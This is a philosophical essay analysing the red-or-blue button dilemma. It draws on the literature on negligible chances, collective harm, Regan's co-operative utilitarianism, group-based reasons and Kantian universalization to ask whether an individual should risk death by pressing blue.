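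The grief of the voter's family is an unselfish reason to choose red, but counting every family's grief equally leaves an impartial voter's cutoff unchanged. Suppose that each death does as much harm to the dead person's family and friends as the loss of one more life. The voter's death is then twice as bad as before, but saving the strangers whom a blue majority would save is also worth twice as much, because they have families too.

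Counting everybody's grief strengthens the case for blue if the voter favours themselves. Take a voter with a *w* of 3 and the belief above. Without grief, pressing blue has a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5, so the voter prefers red. With grief, the gain rises to 2 and the loss is half of 3 + 1, which is also 2, so the voter is indifferent. This calculation is rough because in a disaster on this scale many of the mourners would die as well, and others would lose several people at once. Still, grief supports red only if the voter gives extra weight to their own family's grief. Many people think they should, but that extra weight comes from partiality towards one's family rather than from counting deaths.

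The effects on society could also matter. Several people in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* fear that losing about 40 per cent of humanity would wreck whatever was left, while another replies that Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of its population. If the death of half of humanity is worse than four billion separate deaths, the left side of the rule grows and the cutoff rises. If it is twice as bad per person, a voter who was indifferent at a *w* of 1 becomes indifferent at a *w* of 2. One more death among billions hardly harms society further, so this consideration favours blue for anyone who accepts the rest of the calculation.

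In a variation from the same thread, if blue falls short, each blue press kills a random person instead of the one who pressed it. This separates self-weight from the other reasons for pressing red. Neither button is now noticeably safer for the voter, so every voter should reason as though *w* were 1. One commenter says that if all lives are equally valuable, the change should make no difference to anyone's choice. But if someone thinks every blue share between 25 and 75 per cent is equally likely, and presses red in the original because they count their own life as worth five others, they should switch to blue in the new version.

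The person who proposed the variation expects it to drive more people to red. That could well be true, because a blue-presser in the new version gambles with the life of someone who never agreed to it. Another commenter thinks respect for personal autonomy makes blue hard to justify in that version. A voter who refuses to press blue for that reason objects to how the deaths would come about, so the objection doesn't depend on what share of people are expected to press blue.

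## Whether a tiny chance of saving many can be ignored

A calculation of expected deaths can multiply a one-in-four-billion chance by four billion lives. Someone can accept every number in the calculation and still refuse to act on such a small chance. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about acts that almost never matter individually but matter a great deal together, mostly using voting, pollution and meat-eating as examples.

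### Small harms and small chances

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) contains one of the best-known examples. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers about to have lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit has clearly harmed someone. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

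Glover argues that unnoticeable harms count in proportion. If it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. This rule fits the bean case, since every bandit still eats a hundred beans, but not the button case. If blue falls a billion votes short, one more person pressing red doesn't add even a fraction of a death. Glover did not extend the rule to elections either, because a sharp line separates winning from losing.

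If a sharp line divides one outcome from another, a single act contributes a chance of crossing it. In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that ignoring very small chances is a mistake when the stakes are very large. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett quotes Parfit's main example. Suppose nuclear engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and each of many reactor components has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically each day. A hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run this risk a million times in ten days, making the chance of at least one catastrophe about 63 per cent. Parfit concludes that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored."

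The reactor risks add up because the components fail independently, but voters' chances of being pivotal are not independent. If blue wins by a single vote, all four billion of its voters were pivotal, but if it wins by a million, none was. Suppose a voter thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely, which gives them a one in four billion chance of being pivotal. Even with eight billion people voting, the chance that anyone will be pivotal is then only about one in two billion. Ignoring the reactor risks would soon lead to an explosion, but humanity could vote on the buttons every day for a million years without one press ever deciding the result. Any case for counting a voter's chance therefore has to rest on the size of the stakes alone.

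### Trigger points

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, makes that case with supermarket chickens. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases then change nothing. But if a shopper has no idea how many chickens the shop will sell that day, there is a one in 25 chance that the total will be an exact multiple of 25, in which case one fewer purchase would have meant one fewer crate. A one in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens has an expected effect of one chicken. The crate size doesn't matter, because a larger crate reduces the chance and increases the effect in the same proportion. For consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, buying the chicken is therefore as bad in expectation as having one bred to order.

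Kagan admits an exception. If a reliable caller told the shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a 67th purchase would make no difference, and a consequentialist would not object to it.

The same reasoning is less conclusive for the buttons. In a group of 20, the first ten blue presses each add a death, the eleventh saves ten people, and the other nine change nothing. The effects of all 20 presses add up to zero because everyone lives whether all press red or all press blue. A voter who thinks their press is equally likely to fall anywhere in that sequence should therefore expect it to cause as many deaths as it prevents, which is why the flat belief leaves an impartial person indifferent. Kagan's argument shows that an impartial voter can't dismiss blue merely because a decisive press is rare, but it doesn't show that they should choose blue.

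The button game also has only one trigger. A voter may be three billion presses away from the only total that matters, so the chance that one press changes the outcome depends on a forecast of how others will vote. A shopper doesn't need to forecast the day's sales, because the next crate is never more than 25 purchases away, however many chickens the shop sells.

### Harms with no visible trigger

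Kagan's argument works only if every such case has a trigger somewhere, and some seem to have none. Kagan adapts one from Parfit, in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Together the switches cause agony, but each adds so little current that the victim can't feel the difference. Kagan argues that the case is impossible as described. The victim would say it doesn't hurt when all the switches are off and that it does when all are on, and that answer couldn't change if no switch changed how the victim felt.

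Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), she accuses Kagan of simply dismissing the Sorites, the puzzle in which adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, although a million grains clearly are a heap. "In pain" may be vague in the same way, with no particular switch at which the term starts to apply.

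Hedden offers no solution to the puzzle but thinks the consequentialist can do without one. What matters is how much pain the victim is in, and "exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as none. So some neighbouring settings must differ in how painful they are, even if the victim can't tell which. Richard Yetter Chappell had already answered Nefsky along similar lines in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), holding that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them do a lot.

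Nobody has to settle this to choose a button, because the votes have an exact total, the rules set the exact total at which people stop dying, and death is not an imperceptible harm. Only with infinitely many voters would there be no point at which one vote could change the outcome. Hedden imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch, who all go to hell if infinitely many of them flip it and to heaven otherwise. Flipping one switch can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person's chance of mattering is exactly zero, whereas with eight billion voters it is very small but above zero.

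### Knowing that the trigger is far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that there is always a trigger, but disputes Kagan's estimate of the chance of reaching it. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has one chance in 5,000 of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But the customer knows Richard's sales figures. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that a purchase hits the trigger exactly is about one in 80 billion, and its expected effect is about 60 billionths of a shirt.

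Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and these buffers absorb one person's choices long before a farmer could notice them. The expected effect of a purchase is then far smaller than the average effect per purchase.

Hedden replies that a buffer moves the trigger without removing it. Unlike Richard's customer, real shoppers don't know where the trigger is or how many other people buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say roughly how many purchases it takes to change the number of chickens that farmers raise in the long run. Because of this ignorance, Kagan's original argument still applies to real shoppers. Hedden agrees that a person who knows they are nowhere near a trigger is often free to act as they like. For example, it would be a disaster if nobody produced food, but people in other jobs do nothing wrong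 by not farming, because they know that plenty of others farm.

Like Richard's customer, a voter facing the buttons knows where the trigger is, because the rules set it at half the votes. Unlike the customer, the voter has no record of how people choose when the threat is real. Hedden distinguishes voting from buying chickens on similar grounds, since citizens know the voting rule and can use polls to judge how close the race is. Online polls are a much poorer guide to the buttons, because nobody who answered one was in danger. A voter who still feels sure that 35 per cent will press blue is in the position of Richard's customer and has almost no reason to press blue for the sake of the outcome. Hedden's reply holds for a voter who thinks the blue share could be anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent.

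Chappell takes a different approach to Budolfson's argument in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), arguing that if buffers are so large that one person needn't bother to give up meat, then a group probably needn't bother either, so individual and collective duties don't conflict. In the button game, this holds only for groups too small to change the outcome. If 10 per cent of humanity is going to press blue, neither one more press nor a hundred million more would help, but another 3.2 billion or so would save everyone. So there can be a group that ought to press blue, if it could act as one, even though any member who pressed blue alone would only add a death.

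In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell also points out that someone weighing a change for moral reasons should be very unsure how many others are about to do the same, and so shouldn't assume that the trigger will stay far off. This point applies well to a vote that many people online have spent weeks arguing about.

### How little probability may lie near one half

Barnett's defence of voting assumes that voting costs little and that the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least one in *N*. Barnett supposes that one candidate's spending plans are 5 per cent more efficient than the other's, which would be worth about 500 dollars a year to each American, far more than the cost of a trip to the polls. The expected benefit of pressing blue does not exceed the risk by such a wide margin. With a one in *N* chance of being decisive, pressing blue saves half a life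 in expectation, so an impartial person should press it only if red is no more likely to win than blue. An error in estimating that chance can therefore change whether to press blue, even if it would hardly matter for an election.

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, dispute Barnett's assumption that a favourite is at least as likely to tie as to lose by any particular margin. They describe a candidate heading for 52 per cent whose support includes a guru's followers, about 4 per cent of the electorate. If the guru switches sides, all the followers do too, and the candidate gets 48 per cent. A tie is therefore less likely than either result. A late terrorist attack or a group of voters that pollsters may have missed could have the same effect, because in each case many votes move together.

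Votes on the buttons could well be correlated too, if humanity either panics or rallies. Suppose a voter thinks the two equally likely, and expects the blue share to follow a bell curve centred on 30 per cent if people panic and 70 per cent if they rally, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each case. The chance of a tie then drops to about one in three trillion. Pressing blue saves about a thousandth of a life in expectation but carries a 50 per cent risk of death, so an impartial person should press red.

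A little doubt about that forecast makes a tie much more likely, but not likely enough to change the choice. If the voter gives the forecast 90 per cent of their confidence and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over every possible blue share, the chance of a tie rises nearly fortyfold, but a blue vote still saves only about a twentieth of a life on average. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast differs in kind from uncertainty about the result, and that a voter shouldn't simply average it in. They don't say what the voter should do instead, and someone who has to press a button today has few alternatives to averaging.

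Budolfson's objection therefore still holds as a claim about how the vote is likely to go. It gives people a strong reason to choose red if they have good grounds to think that the vote won't be close, but merely knowing that close votes are rare gives them no reason to do so.

### Giving tiny chances no weight

Some philosophers would reject the calculation even with a forecast that favours blue. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that people may treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they couldn't happen. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Its main attraction is that it avoids fanaticism, the view that a big enough prize outweighs a certain good however slim the chance of winning it.

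The no-difference argument needs the further premise that tiny chances can be ignored. If we ignore the chance of a tie, pressing red is sometimes better than pressing blue and never worse, so even an impartial person should press red.

Whether the tie is improbable enough to ignore depends on the cutoff. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for everyday life. The probability of a tie, one in four billion, is far below both, but it is 500,000 times Monton's cutoff of about one in two quadrillion. Under that cutoff, even a voter who expects 35 per cent blue with a standard deviation of 3 points has to take the tie into account, though it will hardly affect the choice.

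Higher cutoffs have odd results. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and an impartial voter thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely. In a city with 1.9 million other voters, the chance of a tie is just above the cutoff, so the voter counts it and presses blue. With 2.1 million, the chance is just below the cutoff, so the voter ignores it and presses red. Yet in both cities, pressing blue saves one life in expectation and carries the same 50 per cent risk of death for the voter. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that anyone who refuses ever to be fanatical must either judge lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences. The voter's switch from blue to red is a mild example of such sensitivity.

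They also suggest that fear of fanaticism is a weak reason to ignore the chance of a tie. In the standard examples of fanaticism, someone gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of trillions of happy lives, and the number of lives can be increased without limit until the gamble outweighs any sure good. But the expected gain from pressing blue stays the same however many people vote, so someone who would press blue in a town of a thousand is not being swayed by larger stakes when they press it among eight billion.

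Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that the limits of what people can know sometimes give good reason to round very low probabilities down to zero. That seems right for a stranger's promise of astronomical riches, where no evidence supports one minute probability over another. But a tie is one possible total among billions, and a voter who thinks a close vote is a real possibility can work out roughly how likely a tie is. The voter can't know how likely a close vote is, but that uncertainty is about a large probability.

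### What counts as one outcome

A deeper problem with ignoring improbable outcomes is that nearly every outcome is improbable when described precisely enough. Cibinel points out in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and it seems wrong to ignore any of them. The button vote is such a lottery. A voter who thinks every blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely gives each exact blue total in that range the same one-in-four-billion chance as a tie. If the voter ignores all of these totals, no outcomes are left to consider.

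The obvious remedy, grouping similar outcomes before applying the cutoff, gives opposite answers for different groupings. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends it for payoffs that vary continuously. If the voter groups the vote totals by the effect of pressing blue, the tie forms its own group and falls below the cutoff. If they instead group all results between 49 and 51 per cent, the group has a 4 per cent chance, which no one would ignore. It contains 160 million totals, one of which is the tie. If the result falls in this group, pressing blue saves 25 people on average, so the expected number of lives saved is 4 per cent of 25, or one, the same as in the original calculation.

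If cases are sorted by the effects of a press, which may seem more natural because the voter cares about effects, the cutoff applies to the case that matters most, the tie, because it is the only one of its kind. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this dependence on description among four drawbacks of leaving out improbable states. Another is that how bad the neglected outcome would be makes no difference. A voter who ignores the tie has the same reason to press red whether a decisive press would save four billion people or one.

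Kreuder leaves the tie out of the payoff table but also allows that the lives at stake may make up for its improbability. These positions are inconsistent, because if the tie is improbable enough to leave out, the number of lives that depend on it can't be a reason to include it.

### Groups of people who ignore tiny chances

People who each ignore tiny chances can also do badly as a group. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defences against it, each cheap and very unlikely to work. Suppose there are ten million rockets, each with a one in two million chance of deflecting the asteroid. If everyone ignores chances below one in a million, nobody launches a rocket. If people launched them all, the chance of success would be over 99 per cent.

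In the button case, if all eight billion people ignore the chance of a tie, they all press red and nobody dies. But suppose 30 per cent press blue regardless, and everyone else is impartial and thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent equally likely. If the others include the chance of a tie in their expected-value reasoning, they press blue and everyone lives. If they ignore it, they press red and the 2.4 billion who pressed blue die, although 1.6 billion and one of the others could have saved them by pressing blue. Expected-value reasoning does better here only because the shared forecast is so uncertain. If each of the others had known that the rest of their group would press red, they would all have pressed red too, and the same 2.4 billion would have died.

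Zhao defends maximizing expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* by arguing that when people think of each decision as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the highest expected value every time. That is good advice for someone who will face many small gambles, since the losses and gains tend to even out. The buttons raise another problem for this defence, because a blue-presser with a 50 per cent chance of dying each round can expect to play only about two rounds. The series would have to include other people's choices too, and a person about to risk their life might fairly ask why the average over all those choices should decide this one.

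Someone who wants to keep the cutoff could apply it to what people do together. The combined effect of 1.6 billion presses is not improbable, and neither is that of ten million rockets. But each voter controls only one press, and the chance that it decides the outcome is as small as before. Anyone who defends the cutoff this way has to explain why one person should be guided by what a whole group could achieve.

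## Reasons that come from what a group can do

One explanation is that people have reasons both as individuals and as members of a group. If humanity could save everyone by pressing blue, a voter may have reason to press blue because it is their part in that rescue, even if their vote wouldn't change whether the rescue succeeds. This contradicts step 2 of the no-difference argument, that only the effects of one's own act count.

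### Dividing the credit

The simplest version of the idea credits each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit tests it on a hundred miners trapped by rising floodwater. Four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift and save them. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then take the empty place. If the rescuer joins the group, their share is a quarter of the hundred lives, or 25, which is more than ten. But the miners will live either way, so a rescuer who joins for the larger share lets ten people die without saving anyone who would otherwise have died.

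In Parfit's second version, which Philosophy Now also presents, nobody can take the fourth rescuer's place, and that rescuer could save fifty people elsewhere. If each rescuer's share of the credit is 25 lives, the fourth does better by leaving to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die. The fourth ought to stay, because the rescue can't succeed with three. Each of the four makes a difference of a hundred lives, although there are only a hundred miners. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a smaller example, in which a debater wins by two judges to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for the debater are each responsible for the whole victory.

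The same mistake is possible with the buttons. Suppose that 100 people vote, of whom 5 press blue whatever happens and 95 choose. Blue needs 51 presses, so 46 of the 95 can save everyone. If exactly 46 press blue and divide the credit for saving the five, each gets credit for about a ninth of a life. Yet if any one of them had pressed red, 50 people would have died. If all 95 press blue, each gets credit for a nineteenth of a life, though any one of them could have pressed red without harming anyone.

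### Judging acts as a set

Parfit rejected shares but still thought that what people do together matters. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Given the other shot, neither shot made things worse for the victim. Parfit holds that such an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody by itself can be what a person ought to do because it belongs to a set that together benefits people. For someone deciding how to act, Parfit adds the condition that the person believes enough others will act the same way.

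Deciding who belongs to the set is difficult. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If 30 out of 100 people press blue and die, any 21 of the 70 red-pressers could have saved them, and the definition doesn't specify which 21. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports another objection, from Ben Eggleston, that the principle commits Parfit to giving weight to mere participation, which would be inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares of the credit.

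Parfit later gave up the principle. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that the effects of single acts are enough to explain what each person ought to do. A group can act wrongly even if each member acts rightly, just as a group can be strong even if each member is weak. The two shooters are to blame because each had reason to believe that their own shot would kill.

The draft also compares outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. People who have failed to reach the summit together may be in a flat valley, where one person's move changes nothing, or on a lower peak, where anyone who moves alone goes downhill. In a flat valley, Parfit says, each person should try for the summit if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, because trying can't make the outcome worse. If 95 people press red and 5 press blue, they are on a lower peak,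 since one more blue press would raise the deaths from 5 to 6. Parfit notes that even a small drawback to trying turns a flat valley into a lower peak. Most elections are close to being flat valleys, so it is risky to infer a duty to press blue from a duty to vote.

### Regan's rule

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) starts from cases like this one. Under act-utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences, given what everyone else does. If the other 94 press red, the ninety-fifth should press red too. The same is true of each of them, so all 95 can follow the theory perfectly and still let five people die whom they could have saved. They would also be following it if they all pressed blue, so the theory is compatible with the best result but doesn't guarantee it.

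Regan wants a theory that is "adaptable", meaning that the people who follow it, however many there are, always achieve the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. No theory that specifies only which act each person should perform can be adaptable. Under such a theory, a lone voter has to press red when the other 94 are bound to press red. But then all 95 also count as acting correctly when they all press red by choice. Distinguishing the two situations requires a theory that covers how people decide as well as which button they press.

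Under Regan's rule, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, each person should be ready to take part in a joint effort, and should find out who else is willing and able to join, and how the rest will behave. They should then work out the best plan for the willing to follow and do their part in it. The following table applies the rule to the vote of 100, assuming that the unwilling all press red.

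| Willing people among the 95 | Deaths if the willing press red | Deaths if the willing press blue | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | Red |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | Red |
| 45 | 5 | 50 | Red |
| 46 | 5 | 0 | Blue |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | Blue |

With 95 willing people, any plan in which at least 46 press blue saves everyone, but they still have to settle on one. Regan points out that people can often do this without talking by choosing the option that stands out, as most people would say "heads" if told to match a stranger's call of a coin. Here the obvious plan is for all 95 to press blue. Under this plan, 49 of them could also fail to press blue by mistake and everyone would still be saved.

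If too few people are willing to cooperate, following the rule can look selfish. Regan imagines a lawn that can stand about 100 crossings a year, and 500 selfish people who will cross it and ruin it whatever anyone else does. The unselfish may as well cross too. Regan also quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs two people to launch it, where "the lone volunteer can only stand and wait." So a cooperative voter who is the only one of the 95 willing to press blue should press red, and need not be ashamed of it.

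Parfit thinks Regan's theory is needlessly complicated. He argues that people who act on expected consequences can solve such problems by predicting what the others will do, and that Regan's main example is "too easy". Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Even someone who thinks the other is as likely to push as not should push, because half of 10 is more than half of 6.

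The vote of 100 is harder. Suppose that each of the 95 thinks the other 94 will all press the same colour, almost certainly blue. One more blue press is unnecessary if the others press blue, and fatal if they press red. The slightest doubt is enough to make red the better choice for each person, so 95 impartial people who reason from expected consequences would all press red and let the five die. Ninety-five people who follow Regan's rule, and are right to trust each other, would save them. Parfit admits that acting on expected consequences will sometimes lead a group to a worse result, but holds that no other policy would do better overall in coordination problems. That may be true of most such problems, but the complications of Regan's rule are justified in this one.

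### When nobody can learn who is willing

Voters in the button game can't take a show of hands, but according to Regan, cooperation doesn't strictly require one. Two people who have never spoken can cooperate if both are well-meaning and understand the situation, and each is confident that this is true of the other. They need to know only how many people are willing, not which ones. But cooperation guarantees the best result only if people's beliefs about each other are true. Someone who presses blue with 44 other willing people has tried to follow the rule and failed, and 50 people die instead of five. Voters have to press a button now, so they can't avoid this risk by waiting, as the lifeboat volunteer can by staying on the beach until a second one arrives.

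A voter can still ask which plan would be best for the willing if none of them knows how many they are. Suppose that they all have the same information and so choose the same button, that everyone else presses red, and that every number of willing people from 1 to 95 is equally likely. If they choose red, five people die. If they choose blue, they succeed in 50 of the 95 cases, but an average of 28 people die in the other 45. Blue therefore leads to about 13 expected deaths, so red is the better plan. If failure means an average of 28 deaths, blue is better only when its chance of success is above 82 per cent.

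If 30 people press blue regardless, the answer changes, because the willing need to add only 21 presses and there are 30 people to save. If every number of willing people from 1 to 70 is equally likely, blue leads to about 12 expected deaths and red to 30. The two plans lead to about the same number of expected deaths when 13 or 14 out of 100 people press blue regardless. So even for people who think as a group, the case for blue depends on how many others are already in danger. Someone who expects only a few toddlers and eccentrics to press blue regardless should want to be very sure that enough willing people will press it before joining them.

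### Playing one's part

Under Regan's rule, a person's duty depends on what others are willing to do, but many people seem to act for reasons that don't depend on this. Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, describes Sereeta, who votes for the Purple Party although she knows that it will lose in her constituency. Her reason is that the voters could elect the party, which she thinks would be best, and that voting for it is her part in this. Woodard calls this a group-based reason, which is a reason to do one's part in a good pattern of action that the members of some group could perform. Unlike an act-based reason, it doesn't depend on what the individual act achieves.

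Most philosophers who accept group-based reasons add a willingness requirement, under which a person has such a reason only if enough of the others will play their parts. Alexander Dietz, for example, argues in *What We Together Ought to Do* (2016) that people can have reasons collectively, and that a member of the group may then have a reason to do their share, but only when the others will do theirs. On this view, 51 of the 100 voters could together have strong reason to press blue while one of them has none because the others won't press it.

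Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, rejects the requirement that others be willing to cooperate. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who can support his family only by taking a job in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, someone equally able will take the job. Woodard thinks George should still refuse, because refusing is his part in a general boycott, even though no boycott will happen. Woodard also considers a person deciding whether to go on a diet, who doesn't rule it out just because they predict that they will give in. In the same way, predicting that others won't cooperate doesn't show that the group couldn't cooperate.

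Woodard recognises that the comparison is imperfect. A person's decision to diet affects whether they keep to it, but a voter's decision to press blue has no effect on what strangers press. He replies that in both cases a prediction does not change what the options are, though it may affect how strong the reasons are. This shows that a blue majority remains possible, but it is less clear why a possibility that nobody expects should give one person a reason to press blue.

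In the button case, dropping the willingness requirement gives voters a group-based reason to press red as well as one to press blue, because everyone pressing red is also a good pattern and each adult could play their part in it. The reason for blue is stronger only if some voters can't play their part in unanimous red. Toddlers probably can't, since they can reach the red button but can't choose it for the sake of the pattern. If every voter is a lucid adult, the two reasons seem equally strong, so Woodard's account doesn't favor blue.

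In *Rationality and the unit of action*, Woodard also argues that these reasons need not involve magical thinking. A voter can press blue as their part in a rescue without believing that this will make anyone else join in.

### Helping and taking part

Julia Nefsky, who had argued against Kagan that some collective harms have no trigger, offers a different account in *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017). She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without changing it. On her account, an act can help, and so a person can have a reason to do it, if it is still possible at the time that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way. Once that is no longer possible, further acts of the same kind are superfluous.

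A blue press in an uncertain vote meets this condition. Blue may lose because too few people press it, so a press may help blue to win, even if the final margin is a billion. Another press can't help if blue has certainly won already. It also can't help if blue has certainly lost, because then there will be no rescue. Contrary to the no-difference argument, the account explains why someone who presses blue in a narrow victory can reasonably claim to have helped, even if their press wasn't decisive. But it doesn't determine how much risk to one's life such help is worth, and the chance to be one of four billion helpers may not be worth much.

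Christopher Kutz is more concerned with responsibility for harm. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when thousands of airmen set off a firestorm that would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whatever difference they made themselves. They count as participants because each intends to do their part in a joint undertaking.

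This principle fits blue-pressers better than red-pressers. Many people who press blue intend to take part in a rescue. Someone who presses red for safety doesn't intend to take part in anything joint, and would be just as safe if everyone else pressed blue. Kutz extends the principle, more tentatively, to drivers who pollute the air together without planning to. Red-pressers arguably resemble these drivers, though each driver adds some pollution and an individual red-presser may add nothing to the deaths. Even if red-pressers were partly responsible for the deaths, it wouldn't follow that they had a duty to die trying to prevent them.

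### Whether strangers can have a duty together

If a voter has a duty to play their part in what humanity ought to do, it seems that humanity must be able to have duties. But eight billion people voting in private are about as uncoordinated as a group can be, and Woodard reports a disagreement about whether uncoordinated groups can have obligations of their own. Felix Pinkert holds that they can, while Holly Lawford-Smith argues that they can't because they can't act as collective agents.

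Virginia Held argues in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that strangers in a subway car who could together stop one passenger from killing another are responsible for failing to act if it would be obvious to any reasonable person what they should do. The button vote does poorly by this standard because most people find the answer obvious but split roughly evenly over which answer it is.

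Woodard's account avoids the problem because it requires only that each member could do their part, and every voter can press the blue button. The group itself doesn't need to be able to act or have duties. Parfit similarly says that only individuals make decisions and only individuals deserve blame. On that view, saying that humanity "acted wrongly" by letting half of itself die would mean that people could have done better together, but would leave open what any one of them should have done. So the lack of a group duty doesn't rule out group-based reasons, but it does make them look less like duties, since a person who ignores one has not let down anybody who was counting on them.

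### When the attempt will probably fail

Sereeta loses nothing by voting Purple, so her example can't show how much a group-based reason weighs against death. One objection to dropping the willingness requirement is that doing so seems to recommend recklessness, such as driving on the other side of the road because everyone could. Woodard answers that group-based reasons exist alongside act-based ones, and that the act-based reason not to cause a crash outweighs the group-based reason to switch sides. Woodard also thinks group-based reasons are usually weak when others are unwilling to cooperate.

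In another of Williams's examples, Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them, and if he refuses, Pedro will have them all shot. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* explains, Jim has a group-based reason not to shoot, since not shooting is his part in the pattern in which nobody shoots and nobody dies. But Woodard thinks Jim should shoot, because the lives at stake matter more than playing a part in a pattern that won't happen.

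Someone who is fairly sure that blue will lose is in a similar position. They have a group-based reason to press blue, but it is weak because others won't cooperate, and pressing blue will probably add a death. By Woodard's standard, they should press red. Dietz argues in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* (2020) that a person may sometimes be right not to do their part, even when the group needs them, because they have reasons of their own that the group doesn't share. The wish to stay alive is plausibly such a reason, and if it can excuse someone whose part is essential, it can more easily excuse someone whose part almost certainly isn't.

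Regan and Dietz hold that a person has reason to press blue only if enough others will cooperate, and Parfit's original principle also requires the person to believe that they will. Nefsky requires only that blue might win and might fall short. Kutz holds people accountable for what they join in doing, but does not say that they must join. Only Woodard's account gives a reason to press blue however many others press red, and that reason is too weak to justify pressing blue when doing so will probably kill the person.

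## Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

People who stay home on election day or pick flowers in a public park sometimes hear "What if everybody did that?" People who say this usually mean that an act can be wrong because of what would happen if everyone did it, even if one missing ballot or flower doesn't matter. If they are right, step 2 of the no-difference argument is false, and a voter might have a duty to press blue even though one press changes nothing. Such a duty could be stricter than Woodard's group-based reasons, which are usually weak when others won't cooperate.

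### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, including its purpose, such as "I will press red to stay alive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that, for Kant, an act gets its moral worth from its motive, whatever it achieves. On this view, someone who drowns trying to save a child has acted just as well as someone who succeeds.

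To apply the test, a person imagines everyone acting on the same maxim. Kant's examples include borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone did that, lenders would stop believing such promises, and no one could borrow this way. Neither button choice fails in this way, since everyone survives whether they all press red to stay alive or all press blue to save everybody.

Kant also argued that people who never help others couldn't want everyone to live like that, because they will need help themselves some day. A blue-presser can argue that anybody might press blue by mistake and would then want to be rescued. That is a good argument against complete indifference, but many red-pressers have a narrower maxim, something like "I won't risk my life for strangers when my help will almost certainly change nothing". A person could accept everyone living by that maxim, even knowing that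 they might be the stranger, because it would also excuse them from dying for others. Kant left people some freedom to decide when and how much to help.

Kant's view probably does not require anyone to press blue in a hopeless vote either. If a voter's maxim is to press blue to save lives, but they are sure that blue will lose, pressing it does not serve their purpose. The worth of an attempt may not depend on its success, but it is hard for a voter to try to save lives by pressing blue if they believe this is impossible.

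### The generalization argument

Marcus Singer's *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) argues that if the results of everyone doing something would be bad, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. The argument works well against tax evasion. But if all the voters are lucid adults, it doesn't count against pressing either button, because a unanimous vote for either one saves everyone.

If toddlers vote too, the argument supports pressing blue. Suppose 400 million voters are too young to follow any rule, and half of them press blue. Those 200 million children die if everyone else presses red, but nobody dies if everyone else presses blue.

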